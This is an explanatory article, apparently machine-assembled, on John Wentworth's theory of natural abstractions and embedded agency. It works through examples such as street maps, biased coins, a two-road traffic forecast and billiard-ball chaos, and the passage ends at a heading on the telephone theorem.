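# Natural abstractions: which details a model can discard and still be useful

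## What it means for a model to leave details out

An abstraction is a simplified model of a system that leaves out details but can still be used to answer certain questions about the system. Maps, physical laws and circuit diagrams are all abstractions. Since 2019, the researcher John Wentworth has tried to work out mathematically which details a model can leave out and still be useful, and whether different minds would discard the same ones.

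Wentworth's stock example, from *What is Abstraction?* (2019), is a street map of New York City. The map leaves out the width of the streets, the potholes, the power lines and water mains, the building facades, the signs and the stoplights. People can still use it to answer many questions about distance and reachability. Someone who wants to know how far Times Square is from the Metropolitan Museum can measure the distance between them on the map and multiply by the scale. They can also check whether the shortest walk from Times Square to Central Park begins along Broadway. But they can't use the map to find out whether a lorry will fit down a side street or what lies under the asphalt.

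Wentworth calls the detailed system the territory and the smaller model the map. A query is a question that someone asks of the map, hoping the answer will hold in the territory. In *Cartographic Processes* (2019), he says that a map matches a territory only relative to a class of queries about the territory, which one must be able to translate into queries on the map and answer reliably.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan introduced Wentworth as an independent alignment researcher who works on formalising abstraction. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Wentworth publishes most of his work as posts on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and wrote the later papers with David Lorell.

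In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, Adam Shimi (2020), another researcher on the Forum, described Wentworth as studying "what can be thrown out of the perfect model" to leave a model that is smaller, is not self-referential and still serves a particular purpose. A self-referential model contains a representation of itself or its user. A perfect model of the world would have to be self-referential, since its user is part of the world. Shimi raised the question in passing, before claiming that describing a system by its goal is an abstraction of this kind.

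### Useful abstractions are mostly approximate

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. A physicist who wants to know the pressure ignores nearly all of this and keeps only the temperature, the number of particles and the volume of the container. For an ideal gas, those three numbers determine the pressure. The prediction is extremely accurate, but it assumes that the gas started near equilibrium. If someone had just pushed all the molecules into one corner of the container, the three numbers would be the same, but the pressure on the far wall would be much lower than predicted.

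The transistor circuit is a cruder case. An engineer arranges transistors and wires into a NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. From then on the engineer thinks only in zeros and ones. But the wires carry continuous voltages. The engineer counts both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as zero, and noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output.

Mathematicians and programmers are used to abstractions that never fail like this. The formula n + n = 2n leaves out the value of n and is true for every value. Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) treats such exact cases, which have "zero fuzz", as unusual, and most of the interesting problems involve abstractions that are not exact. Any workable criterion for discarding details must therefore allow some error.

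### Fixing the questions first

Wentworth's first criterion starts from the queries. Take a detailed model M and a set of queries Q, then build a smaller model M′ by keeping exactly the information in M that is relevant to Q and discarding the rest. Since most predictions about real systems are uncertain, he treats an answer as a probability. The smaller model has to give the same probabilities as the detailed one:

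P(Q | M′) = P(Q | M)

The vertical bar means "given". In practice, the two sides only need to be equal within a tolerance, so a detail can be left out if removing it changes no answer by more than an agreed amount.

A small invented road network shows how much depends on the choice of Q. It has four junctions, A, B, C and D, and five streets between them.

| Street | Length | Width | Potholes | Water main, distance from kerb | Water main, depth |
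|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 300 m | 12 m | 4 | 1.5 m | 1.2 m |
| A–C | 200 m | 9 m | 0 | no main | no main |
| B–C | 250 m | 9 m | 7 | 2.0 m | 1.3 m |
| B–D | 400 m | 14 m | 2 | no main | no main |
| C–D | 620 m | 10 m | 3 | 3.5 m | 1.1 m |

Suppose the queries ask for the distance between every pair of junctions, with a tolerance of 50 metres. The mapmaker can discard the widths, the potholes and everything about the water main. The mapmaker can also erase an entire street, C–D. It is 620 metres long, but going from C to D through B takes 250 + 400 = 650 metres, which is only 30 metres more. No other shortest route uses C–D, since the trip from A to D is 700 metres through B and 820 through C. With a tolerance of 20 metres, C–D would have to stay. B–C has to stay in either case, because without it a trip of 250 metres becomes a detour of 500. With the 50-metre tolerance, the map therefore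 keeps four lengths and a record of which junctions they join. If the only query were the distance from A to D, the mapmaker would need to keep only the number 700.

Now a repair crew asks where to dig to reach the water main, and will accept an error of 20 centimetres. The model can leave out the street lengths, because changing C–D from 620 metres to 900 would not change any answer. The three depths are all within 10 centimetres of 1.2 metres, so the model can use 1.2 metres for every street. It must keep the three distances from the kerb, which differ too much to replace with one figure, and the record of which streets have a main.

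This second map also has four measurements, none of them shared with the first. The street that the distance map could leave out is now one of the three that matter. Only the widths and the potholes are useless for both purposes. Wentworth points out in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* that a real construction job may need both maps. Using separate maps of one territory consistently is a problem in its own right.

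### The tools from probability

The tolerances above were in metres and centimetres because the answers were lengths. When the answers are probabilities, researchers use measures from information theory, which an example with two coins can introduce.

A bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads nine times in ten, the other one time in ten. Somebody picks a kind at random and flips two coins of that kind. A probability distribution assigns a number to every possible outcome, with the numbers adding up to one:

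Σ P(x) = 1

The probability of two heads is ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. Two tails also have probability 0.41, and the two mixed outcomes have probability 0.09 each. For two independent fair coins, all four outcomes would have probability 0.25.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a single fair flip:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Two independent fair coins have an entropy of 2 bits. The pair from the bag has only 1.68 bits because the two coins tend to land the same way, although each coin alone has 1 bit.

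Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.68 = 0.32 bits for the coins from the bag and zero for two fair coins. Mutual information also distinguishes good summaries from bad ones of the same size. If we flip two fair coins and the query is whether they match, one possible one-bit summary records whether they match, and another records how the first coin landed. The first has 1 bit of mutual information with the answer, the maximum possible, while the second has none.

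The kind of coin in the bag is a latent variable: a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a model introduces to explain what they do observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use a die of unknown bias as their standard example. One sees the rolls and infers the bias. In formula, a latent Λ (the Greek capital lambda) accounts for the observed variable by averaging over the values λ that it might have:

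P(x) = Σ P(λ) P(x | λ)

That sum gave the 0.41 above. The idea applies to more than dice. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a forum post explaining the pair's work, argues that even one particular ball is a latent, because the brain puts together "this ball" from visual and tactile data. The post also responds to the obvious objection that brains do not seem to contain tables of probabilities. According to the post, Wentworth claims only that a probabilistic model approximates the behaviour of capable minds well, whatever mechanism they run on.

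Conditional independence holds when, once the latent is known, the observed variables tell nothing more about each other:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

Someone who knows that both coins are heads-heavy gives two heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and seeing how the first coin lands does not change their forecast for the second. All 0.32 bits of information shared by the coins came from the latent.

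A causal graph draws such relations as arrows from causes to effects. Here one arrow runs from the kind of coin to each flip, and the picture is shorthand for a product:

P(λ, x₁, x₂) = P(λ) P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

The arrows add information about what happens when someone intervenes, which the probabilities alone do not contain. A person who sees the first coin land heads should raise the probability of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.82, because the first coin is evidence about the kind. A person who places the first coin heads up by hand learns nothing about the kind and should stay at 0.5. Wentworth wants a model to answer both kinds of query, since an agent that plans has to ask what would happen if it acted. His simplest recipe for making a causal graph smaller is to merge a group of nodes into one, provided that the group's combined causes mostly do not overlap with its effects. *Cartographic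 Processes* gives the example of the air in a room. The molecules get their kinetic energy mostly from the same places, the walls and one another, so one node for a gas with a temperature can replace them all.

The last tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q does as a stand-in for the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree everywhere and grows as they differ more. A model that ignores the bag and treats its two coins as independent and fair has a divergence of 0.32 bits from the truth. This equals the mutual information because the model leaves out only the link between the coins. Wentworth and Lorell use KL divergence to measure error throughout. A graph holds to within ε if the divergence between the true distribution and the product the graph represents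 is at most ε. The graph with arrows from the latent to the flips has an error of zero, while a graph of only the two flips, with no arrow between them, holds to within 0.32 bits.

### How much a summary leaks, and who picks the queries

These tools turn the query criterion into something one can calculate. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, did this in a way close to Wentworth's construction. Beren Millidge, then at the University of Oxford, took up the programmers' saying that all abstractions leak, meaning that some discarded detail always finds its way back into the behaviour of the system. He measured the leak by comparing two answers to the same query. One comes from the real system. The other comes from a system rebuilt from the summary alone, with everything that the summary leaves open set to the most uncertain distribution compatible with it. For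 a query Q, a system x and a summary a, the leak is

L = D( Q(p(x)) ‖ Q(m(a)) )

where p(x) is the true distribution and m(a) the rebuilt one. For a set of queries Millidge takes the average, weighted by how often each query comes up.

Suppose the summary of the coins from the bag contains only the fact that each coin, taken alone, lands heads half the time. The most uncertain distribution compatible with that fact gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25. For the query "did the first coin land heads?" the real system and the rebuilt one both give 0.5, so the leak is zero. For "do the coins match?" the real system gives 0.82 and the rebuilt one gives 0.5, so the leak is 0.32 bits. Whether the summary is a good abstraction of the coins therefore depends on the query.

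Millidge's example is a uniform mass rolling along a frictionless plane, which doesn't exist. The model leaves out friction rather than averaging or blurring the details of a real plane, and it is a good abstraction for queries that friction barely affects. At one extreme, where the query is for the entire system, his measure becomes maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting a model to data. At the other extreme, where the answer is the same for every input, every summary is perfect.

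That second extreme results from a weakness that Wentworth had already identified in his own definition. In *What is Abstraction?* he tried to write down the queries that go with the sentence "I am going to play tennis", and ended up listing whatever the sentence was informative about, such as whether he would hold a racket within the hour or answer his phone. He called this "cheating". Anything is a map of anything if one may choose the queries after looking at the map. His *Public Static* (2020), a tidier restatement from six months later, adds a practical complaint. A user needs an efficient way to know which queries a map supports, and checking each one against the detailed model defeats the purpose of having a map.

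Readers of the 2019 post found other gaps. One asked about a summary that contains all the right information in encrypted form, where finding the key requires solving a problem that is too hard in practice. This summary is a valid abstraction under the definition, even though nobody could use it. Wentworth replied that he had assumed unlimited computing power, and that he expected a version of probability theory for reasoners with limited computing power to rule such cases out. He did not supply one there, so the criterion as it stands covers what information a map contains but not how hard it is to extract.

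Another reader invented the concept "ana" for DNA strings whose MD5 hash (a scrambled number computed from the text) is prime. Ana is worthless to almost everyone, but it is the right concept for someone who wants to produce as many such strings as possible. On this view, a concept's usefulness depends only on the purpose, not on the territory being modeled. The reply in the thread was that this is logically right but matters less than it seems, because writing DNA as a string of four symbols serves a very wide variety of goals, while ana serves hardly any.

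Wentworth's solution, still an intuition in 2019, was that some large sets of queries all need roughly the same information. For example, temperature, volume and particle number are enough to predict almost any later large-scale measurement of a gas, regardless of who makes it or why. He called such cases natural abstractions and held that they are a property of the world itself. The first commenter on his post rejected this, arguing that ideas are in the mind and that different sets of them are useful for predicting different things.

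## 2019–2020: a model that has to fit inside the world it describes

Wentworth came to abstraction through a problem about agents. An agent is anything that forms a view of the world and acts on it, such as a person, a cat or a robot. Most mathematical theories of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on. An embedded agent is part of the world, so its model of the world has to fit inside the world too.

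*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it models, compares two imaginary players. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is playing real life. Her brain is made of the same stuff as everything around it, and her decisions are part of the world she is trying to predict.

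Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. They usually model him as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every world that a computer program could generate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer program could run AIXI itself, so AIXI can't be part of any world it considers. In 2019 nobody had a comparable theory of Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant argue that to model her surroundings in every detail, she would have to model herself in every detail, and that self-model would need to be as big as she is.

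An agent with an incomplete model can become confident in something false, which is worse than missing a few facts. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that predict well. Most guarantees for this method assume realizability, which means the true world is in the set. Suppose someone adds a fair coin to the bag of heads-heavy and tails-heavy coins from the previous section, and an agent that knows only the two biased kinds starts flipping it. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "heads-heavy" by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. When heads are ahead by three, the odds are 729 to 1. A fair coin will sooner or later put tails ahead by three as well, so the agent swings between near-certainty in two false hypotheses for as long as it keeps flipping.

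If the agent starts from even odds, its total prediction error is still guaranteed to be at most one bit worse than that of the better hypothesis, however long it flips, but both hypotheses are bad. Demski and Garrabrant add that, without realizability, an agent may also estimate latent variables badly and get the causal structure wrong.

Emmy therefore needs high-level models, which contain tables and chairs rather than atoms. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in models of this kind. Standard probability theory does little to help her decide when to switch to a more detailed model, or what to do when two models contradict each other.

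### Wentworth's claim that abstraction comes first

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth claimed that these problems "mostly reduce to problems of abstraction". He presented this as an intuition and did not try to prove it. Emmy, like the maker of a street map, doesn't have room for every detail. Wentworth allowed one exception, a territory so regular that a small description captures it perfectly, but he doubted that many real systems are like that.

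He then listed the questions that a theory of abstraction would have to answer:

- Given a process that makes maps, which queries will its maps answer reliably? Someone might work this out for street maps by watching a cartographer at work.
- Given the way a map corresponds to its territory, how does one translate a query about the territory into a query on the map, and back?
- Given a territory, which kinds of query could a much smaller map answer? Things with bark and branches usually have leaves too, so a small model of "trees" can predict a lot about any one tree.
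- Given a territory and a class of queries, how does one build a map that discards as much as possible and still answers them?
- Given a map and the queries it answers, which territories might it be a map of?
- Given several maps that answer different queries, how can one use them together consistently?

Other parts of embedded agency add requirements. An agent deciding whether to drop an apple on a table needs to work out what would happen if it did, even if it can tell from its own program that it won't. So interventions on the map have to correspond to interventions in the territory, and the agent has to know which parts of the map stand for its own choices. An agent that wants to improve itself needs a map of its own mapmaking, which is harder because its goals are written in terms of the old map and may not carry over to a better one. Wentworth also wanted algorithms that could recognise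 other agents in the territory.

One reader pointed out that the list ignores how much computation it takes to make a map. Game theorists had already studied simplified versions of games with hidden information, and had typically found that computing the best simplification takes at least as much work as solving the full game. A usable theory would need to require maps that can be made with the computation available.

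### When the territory reads the map

Wentworth called self-falsifying predictions the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded models. If the map is part of the territory, things in the territory can react to its predictions in ways that make them false. He imagined an official who checks Google's traffic map and closes roads to make it wrong, but this can also happen without anyone intending it.

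Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two roads. When empty, the main road takes 10 minutes and the back road takes 16. Every 50 cars on a road add one minute for everyone on it. All the drivers check the same app and take whichever road it predicts will be faster.

Whichever road the app forecasts will be faster, publishing the forecast makes it false. If the forecast is the main road, all 1,000 drivers take it and their trip lasts 10 + 20 = 30 minutes, while the empty back road would have taken 16. If the forecast is the back road, they all take that, and their trip lasts 36 minutes, while the main road would have taken 10.

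Only a forecast of a tie can survive. With m cars on the main road, the two times are equal when

10 + m/50 = 16 + (1000 − m)/50

which gives m = 650 and a trip of 23 minutes on either road. But a forecast of a tie doesn't tell anyone which road to take, and if everyone happened to choose the main road it would be wrong again. The app can solve this by giving each driver a separate random recommendation, the main road with probability 0.65 and the back road with probability 0.35. About 650 drivers then take the main road. On a typical day chance shifts that number by about 15 cars, which changes each travel time by about 18 seconds. No driver can expect to save even a second by ignoring the advice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium: nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

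Demski and Garrabrant give a more hostile example. A mapmaker wants to draw the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will look at the map and build a different route, so any single route the mapmaker draws will be wrong. If the builders have two routes to choose from and always pick the one the map gives a lower probability, the mapmaker can still give each a probability of one half, so that neither is less likely than the other.

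Wentworth expected randomisation to play a natural role in maps like these, but he admitted that he hadn't defined the rules of the game or what counts as winning for the map. Those definitions matter in the two-road example because accuracy isn't enough to choose between forecasts. If the drivers would obey any recommendation, the app could send 575 of them down the main road and 425 down the back road, and accurately forecast trips of 21.5 and 24.5 minutes. The average would fall from 23 minutes to about 22.8. But the app could also send everyone down the main road and accurately forecast 30 minutes there and 16 on the empty back road.

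A forecast that people follow works like a thermostat. In *Cartographic Processes*, Wentworth describes a thermostat as a thermometer with map and territory swapped, because the number on the display determines the air temperature instead of the other way around.

### Whether to leave self-reference until later

Wentworth wanted to begin with maps that don't affect their territory. He expected a good theory of these maps to supply the missing rules for maps that do affect it. He also thought that a theory of self-referential maps would need a way to recognise mapmaking processes in the territory, and that the simpler theory would already describe those processes.

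Demski replied in the comments that much of a map's value comes from its effects on the territory, so whoever chooses the map has to watch out for catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies. A standard of accuracy designed for passive maps may also reward the wrong thing. For example, an app scored on the accuracy of its forecasts could do well by making the traffic easy to predict.

Demski's main worry was that self-reference might change what a belief is. Someone who gives a 0.5 probability that a hidden coin landed heads does so because they don't know how it landed. The app gives 0.65 despite having complete information about the roads. It randomises only because a definite answer would make itself wrong. He suspected that these two uses of probability might be fundamentally different, and that the same could be true of different uses of "abstraction".

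Theorists had two partial solutions at the time, but neither satisfied Demski. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and answers at random wherever a definite answer would create a contradiction. It lets agents reason about one another without an infinite loop, but only if they have unlimited computing power. A logical inductor is a program that gradually improves the probabilities it assigns to mathematical statements. Computers can run it in principle, but it looks quite unlike ordinary probability theory and had not yet led to a good theory of decisions. Demski thought someone might find the right concept by studying only passive maps, but he wanted to keep self-reference in mind because it rules out many tempting simplifications.

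Wentworth was more confident that beliefs would turn out to be probabilities. He thought that someone would find an interpretation of probability covering both ignorance and deliberate randomness, and that discarding information would be central to it. In his example, somebody rolls two dice, looks at them, and wants to forget everything about their sum while remembering as much else as possible. The example involves no opponent or self-reference.

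No fixed rule for what to remember can work. Only one roll gives a sum of 2, so a fixed rule always produces the same memory for that sum. For the memory to contain no information about the sum, every other roll must produce that same memory, and then the person remembers nothing about the roll.

A reader found a method that does work. It lists a random pair of dice values for each of the eleven possible sums, then replaces the pair for the true sum with the real roll. If the roll was 3 and 5, the list might contain 1 and 1 for a sum of 2, 2 and 1 for a sum of 3, and so on, with 3 and 5 in the place for 8. Wentworth added that each pair should be weighted by the probability its sum had before the roll. With those weights, someone who reads the list has exactly the same beliefs about the sum as before the roll, but anyone who later learns that the sum was 8 can recover the roll. The two dice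 carry 5.17 bits of information, of which the sum accounts for 3.27. The list keeps the other 1.90, which is the most any method could. So an agent may have to randomise its beliefs just because it has to forget something. This supports Wentworth's choice of starting point, though it doesn't show that forgetting accounts for the randomness in the traffic case.

Demski also thought that a theory should do more than calculate equilibria. The 65 per cent above came from an equation with known travel times, but a real app would have to find that figure by trial and error, and a theory should describe how. He argued that an agent with limited computing power can't be expected to get any single decision right, only to improve over time.

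Wentworth agreed that a full theory would need to cover learning but wanted to understand single decisions first. He argued that people knew cats pursue goals, and could often tell which ones, long before anyone knew that cats evolved. Demski replied that cats don't get everything right on the first try either, and that the theory of single decisions had already had most of the attention, but he encouraged Wentworth to continue. Wentworth's next series of posts, *Abstraction 2020*, is described as "research toward a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency".

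### Programs that contain their own description

The argument resumed in November 2020 in the comments on Shimi's post on goal-directedness. Shimi had written that a model of the world cannot be exact, because a perfect model would need to represent itself, that representation would need to represent itself, and so on forever. The commenter Vladimir Nesov objected that this seemed to rule out quines, which are programs that output their own source code.

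A quine is a program that prints its own text. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text with a gap at %r. The second line prints that text with a quoted copy of the same text in the gap, and the output is exactly the two lines above. The program contains a template and an instruction for filling it in, so it doesn't need to contain a copy of itself that contains another copy, and so on. In the same way, an agent's memory could hold a template from which the agent could generate a description of the entire world, including its own memory. Demski and Garrabrant use this trick in a thought experiment where the program for an agent and the program for its universe refer to each other.

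Shimi conceded that he had confused two problems and proposed a new wording, in which the agent cannot contain an exact model because it is inside the world "and thus smaller". Nesov rejected this too. Two programs can behave identically but differ enormously in length, just as 4 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 are the same number. The description of the world might contain a short program for the agent, while the agent runs a much longer program with the same behaviour, long enough to hold the entire description of the world. Shimi answered that he was only summarising *Embedded Agency*, and quoted its passage about an agent that must model itself in every detail. Nesov called the passage sloppy, although he granted that the words "in every detail" were somewhat useful.

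Nesov is right that self-reference alone doesn't rule out an exact model, but real agents still can't have one because they lack the storage and the time. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, while a world with a million random coin flips has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, so the memory has far too few states to give each history its own. This would be true even if the memory were outside the world. As for time, Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

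### A small model that includes its user

Wentworth objected to Shimi's phrase about a simpler model that is not self-referential, replying that "it's actually the other way around". He wrote that the universe, at the lowest level, is just one big causal graph, and nothing in it refers to itself. That graph is too big to fit in people's heads, so they discard information, sometimes in a way that makes the smaller model self-referential.

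Shimi wasn't sure why the small model was self-referential. Wentworth explained that he is part of the world, so his model of the world has to contain a model of him, and therefore a copy of itself. Shimi asked why Wentworth couldn't treat himself as a black box, with nothing specified inside. Wentworth answered that he could in theory, but that he would still need to model how his actions affect what he sees later, or he couldn't predict anything his actions might influence. He also didn't want to declare any part of the world off-limits. If someone showed him a scan of his own brain, he would want to learn from it.

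The copy doesn't have to take up much space, because the model can use lazy evaluation, a programming technique in which the computer works out a value only when it is needed. A lazy list of all the even numbers stores only a starting number and the rule "add two", and the computer works out the fiftieth number when a user requests it.

On 13 November 2020, four days after Shimi's post, Wentworth worked this out for a simple computer in *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*. The machine has a memory tape and a head that reads and writes one position on the tape at a time. At every step it receives input bits and random bits, and sends output bits. The head's next state depends on its current state, the symbol under it and the incoming bits. The tape changes only where the head is, and the output depends only on the head. These rules, with the starting state and a similar model of the surroundings,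 define a probability for every possible history of the machine, even if it runs forever.

Because the rules are finite, the machine can store them on its tape at the start. The rules have to describe that starting tape, including the rules themselves, and Wentworth uses quining to make this possible. The machine can then apply ordinary probability calculations to a world that includes itself, expanding only the parts needed to answer a query.

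Whether this works depends on the query. Suppose the traffic app has a lazy model of the town that includes the app. To calculate how long the back road takes with 350 cars on it, the app adds 7 minutes to 16 and doesn't use its model of itself. But the number of drivers who will take the back road depends on what the app recommends. If the app simulates itself to find its recommendation, the simulated app has to run the same simulation, and the calculation never ends. The app has to solve for a recommendation that remains correct after the drivers have seen it, as the equation above did. In the comments under Shimi's post, Wentworth guessed that an agent could answer a whole class of such queries efficiently, but he didn't know how to set them up so that the algorithm would always give a correct answer and always stop.

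His post includes a query with no answer. The machine sends out blanks until it has finished calculating, and then sends a 0 or a 1. It is programmed to work out which of the two it is less likely to send first, and to send that one. The calculation may never finish, in which case there is no first 0 or 1, and the query is undefined even for an observer with unlimited computing power. Wentworth concluded that the query is flawed and the model is sound. The machine could also behave consistently by using its random bits to send 0 or 1 with equal probability, although it would need an unusual method of reasoning to arrive at this.

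Most of Shimi's requirement that an abstraction be non-self-referential therefore has to be dropped, since a map can contain itself, and a map for planning has to represent the planner's own choices. Two conditions on queries remain. The answer must stay true after the map has given it, and the map must produce it before the agent has to act. The first condition holds automatically when nothing in the territory reads the map. Passive maps are therefore a reasonable place to start, but they don't settle Demski's question about what beliefs are in the other cases.

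Time limits also affect what an agent should remember. Wentworth suggests that an agent can store each observation and update its beliefs only when a query makes that observation relevant. But an agent with limited memory can't store everything, so it has to decide what to keep before it knows which queries will come. He calls this an obvious use for abstraction.

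## 2020–2021: keeping only the information that matters far away

In 2020 Wentworth proposed a way for an agent to decide what to remember about a part of the world without knowing in advance what questions it will have to answer. The agent keeps the information that is relevant to distant parts and discards the rest. Wentworth expected very little to remain, because many noisy things lie between two distant objects and the noise destroys most of the detail.

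One of his posts from that year opens with the question *Why is abstraction useful?* and describes a person typing "4+3" into a Python window. Inside the processor, the addition is a pattern of continuous voltages in metal and silicon. The exact voltages affect components a few microns away, but only the numbers they represent affect what appears on the screen. Similarly, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the streets at each end separately once they have chosen the highway in between and know roughly when they will arrive.

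To state the condition, take a causal graph and pick out a group of variables X. Let Z be the variables near X, and let Y be any variables outside both, so that X and Y can affect each other only through Z. A summary f(X) keeps enough if, for every such Y,

P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X)

This applies the earlier query criterion to a fixed set of queries, namely all the questions anyone could ask about things far away. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth applies it to electronics. An engineer can ignore the positions of the molecules in a resistor and keep only the rule V = IR, which relates its voltage to its current. Random motion in the parts between the resistor and a distant component wipes out all other information about the molecules.

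"Far away" can also mean far in the future, or many steps away in the graph. The user still has to decide which variables count as nearby, and Wentworth allows that choice to vary with the application. The criterion therefore replaces choosing queries with choosing a scale. A summary made for distant places wouldn't help the repair crew in the earlier road network example, because it would leave out how far the water main is from the kerb, a local detail they need.

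*Public Static* extends the condition to a whole system. Divide the system into chunks X₁ to Xₙ that are all far apart, and summarise each one separately. Given the summaries, the chunks are independent:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | f₁(X₁), …, fₙ(Xₙ)) = Π P(Xᵢ | fᵢ(Xᵢ))

For example, once you know whether two distant wires on a computer chip each carry a zero or a one, knowing the exact voltage in one doesn't help you predict the exact voltage in the other. The coins from the bag behaved the same way once their kind was known.

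A planner also needs the summary to work for interventions. If two routes out of San Francisco reach the same highway at noon, the choice between them should make no difference in Los Angeles. Requiring this of every intervention is too strict for most physical systems, as in the example of the gas pushed into one corner of its container. *Public Static* therefore suggests a weaker test, in which the intervention sets the system to a random detailed state that fits the summary.

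The condition can also miss information that is spread over neighbouring variables. If something far away depends only on whether two fair coins match, knowing one coin gives no information about it, so a summary of that coin can be empty. Wentworth averages over nearby variables when he judges what is relevant, so a summary keeps this information only if both coins are in the same chunk.

A commenter raised a different problem, called row hammer. A program that repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip can disturb the charges in the next row and flip its bits. Details that noise normally wipes out can therefore matter if somebody finds a way to amplify them.

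### Why chaos leaves only a few quantities

Wentworth illustrated the idea with a game of billiards in the slides for his Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. The balls are perfectly round, the table has no friction, and collisions lose no energy.

Suppose balls with a radius of 3 centimetres stand in a long line, 60 centimetres apart, and a player shoots the first one at the second. If the aim is slightly off, the first ball hits the second off-centre, and the second leaves even further off course. For a spacing L and a radius R, each collision multiplies a small error by roughly L/2R, which is ten here. An initial error of a millionth of a degree grows to about one degree after six collisions and ten degrees after seven, so the ball then misses the next one in line.

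Physicists call this exponential growth of small errors chaos. Chaos destroys information even though the motion is reversible. Someone who knew the exact final positions and velocities could work out how the balls started, but an exact position has infinitely many decimal places, and people can measure only the first few. As the balls collide, the large-scale outcome comes to depend on later and later digits, which nobody knows. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, a later restatement of the argument, gives this sensitivity as the reason chaos produces natural concepts.

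The total energy is an exception. Collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total, so a player who knows the total to within 1 per cent will still know it to within 1 per cent after a million collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. If the balls are gas molecules and the table is a box, these quantities are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. They are equivalent to the three numbers used earlier to predict the pressure of a litre of air. After billiards, the slides turn to the gas law, PV = nRT.

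This explains why a summary can leave out most details of a gas, but it doesn't show that every system has a small summary. A system with 10²³ variables might have 10²² conserved quantities. We need experiments to find out how many conserved quantities systems have in practice.

### Counting the dimensions that survive

The Topos slides also contain a list headed "Covariance singular values". The largest five are about 599,000, 122, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. Wentworth explained in April 2021, in the *Background* post for his project, that they were the output of a simulated network.

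The network has 50,000 variables, which lie on a flat surface and connect only to their neighbours. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables with arrows into it, plus random noise. Wentworth suggests picturing a solid object whose small pieces push on one another while heat jiggles them. He picked two groups of variables far apart, of 109 and 129 variables, and asked how many numbers a summary of one group would need to keep all of that group's information about the other.

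The covariance matrix between these groups records how each variable in one varies with each variable in the other, and has 109 × 129 = 14,061 entries. The singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a list of separate channels. Each channel links one weighted sum of variables in the first group to one weighted sum in the second, and its singular value measures the strength of the link. In a network of this type, the summary needs as many quantities as there are channels with a singular value above zero.

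Rounding errors make it hard to tell a tiny value from zero. Wentworth concluded that at most seven of the values were nonzero, and probably only three. About three numbers are therefore probably enough to summarize a group of more than 100 variables.

The list is good evidence of how many channels there are, but not of how much information each one carries. Covariance grows when the variables vary more, so the first channel doesn't carry three million times as much information as the third. A channel between variables that hardly vary can still carry many bits. The list may also leave out some real channels that are too weak for the computer to separate from rounding error.

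Wentworth then compared the first group with a third group elsewhere in the network. About three channels survived again, and two of the weighted sums were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. This overlap matters more for his theory than the small number of channels, because if every distant place needed a different three numbers, an agent would have to know where the queries would come from before deciding what to keep.

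He also checked whether the summary he had found was just the group's boundary. Information can leave a group only by crossing its boundary, so the boundary variables always form an adequate summary. When he enlarged the group, the boundary grew but the number of surviving channels stayed about the same.

The result depends on how Wentworth built the network. If the weights are too small, noise wipes out everything, and if they are too large, a single pattern dominates the whole system. He chose weights on the border between these cases, where he expected small summaries to be least likely. When he replaced the flat surface with random links between any two variables, almost nothing was far apart, and the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and often failed to match.

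Two years later, Wentworth (2023), in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, tried a similar test on gravity. His code places 500 particles at random in one cube and 450 in another cube nearby, then measures how the first cluster's pull on the second changes as the first cluster's particles move. If the clusters were very far apart, the three coordinates of the first cluster's centre of mass would be enough to calculate the change. At the distance he tested, a handful of numbers gave a rough answer, but matching the computer's full precision took about 120, compared with the cluster's 1,500 coordinates. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends on the distance and on how much error the user will accept.

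Neither simulation includes chaos, which Wentworth thinks is probably responsible for many of the useful abstractions in the real world. He notes that the method usually fails in chaotic systems, where the derivatives it relies on grow without limit.

### The telephone theorem

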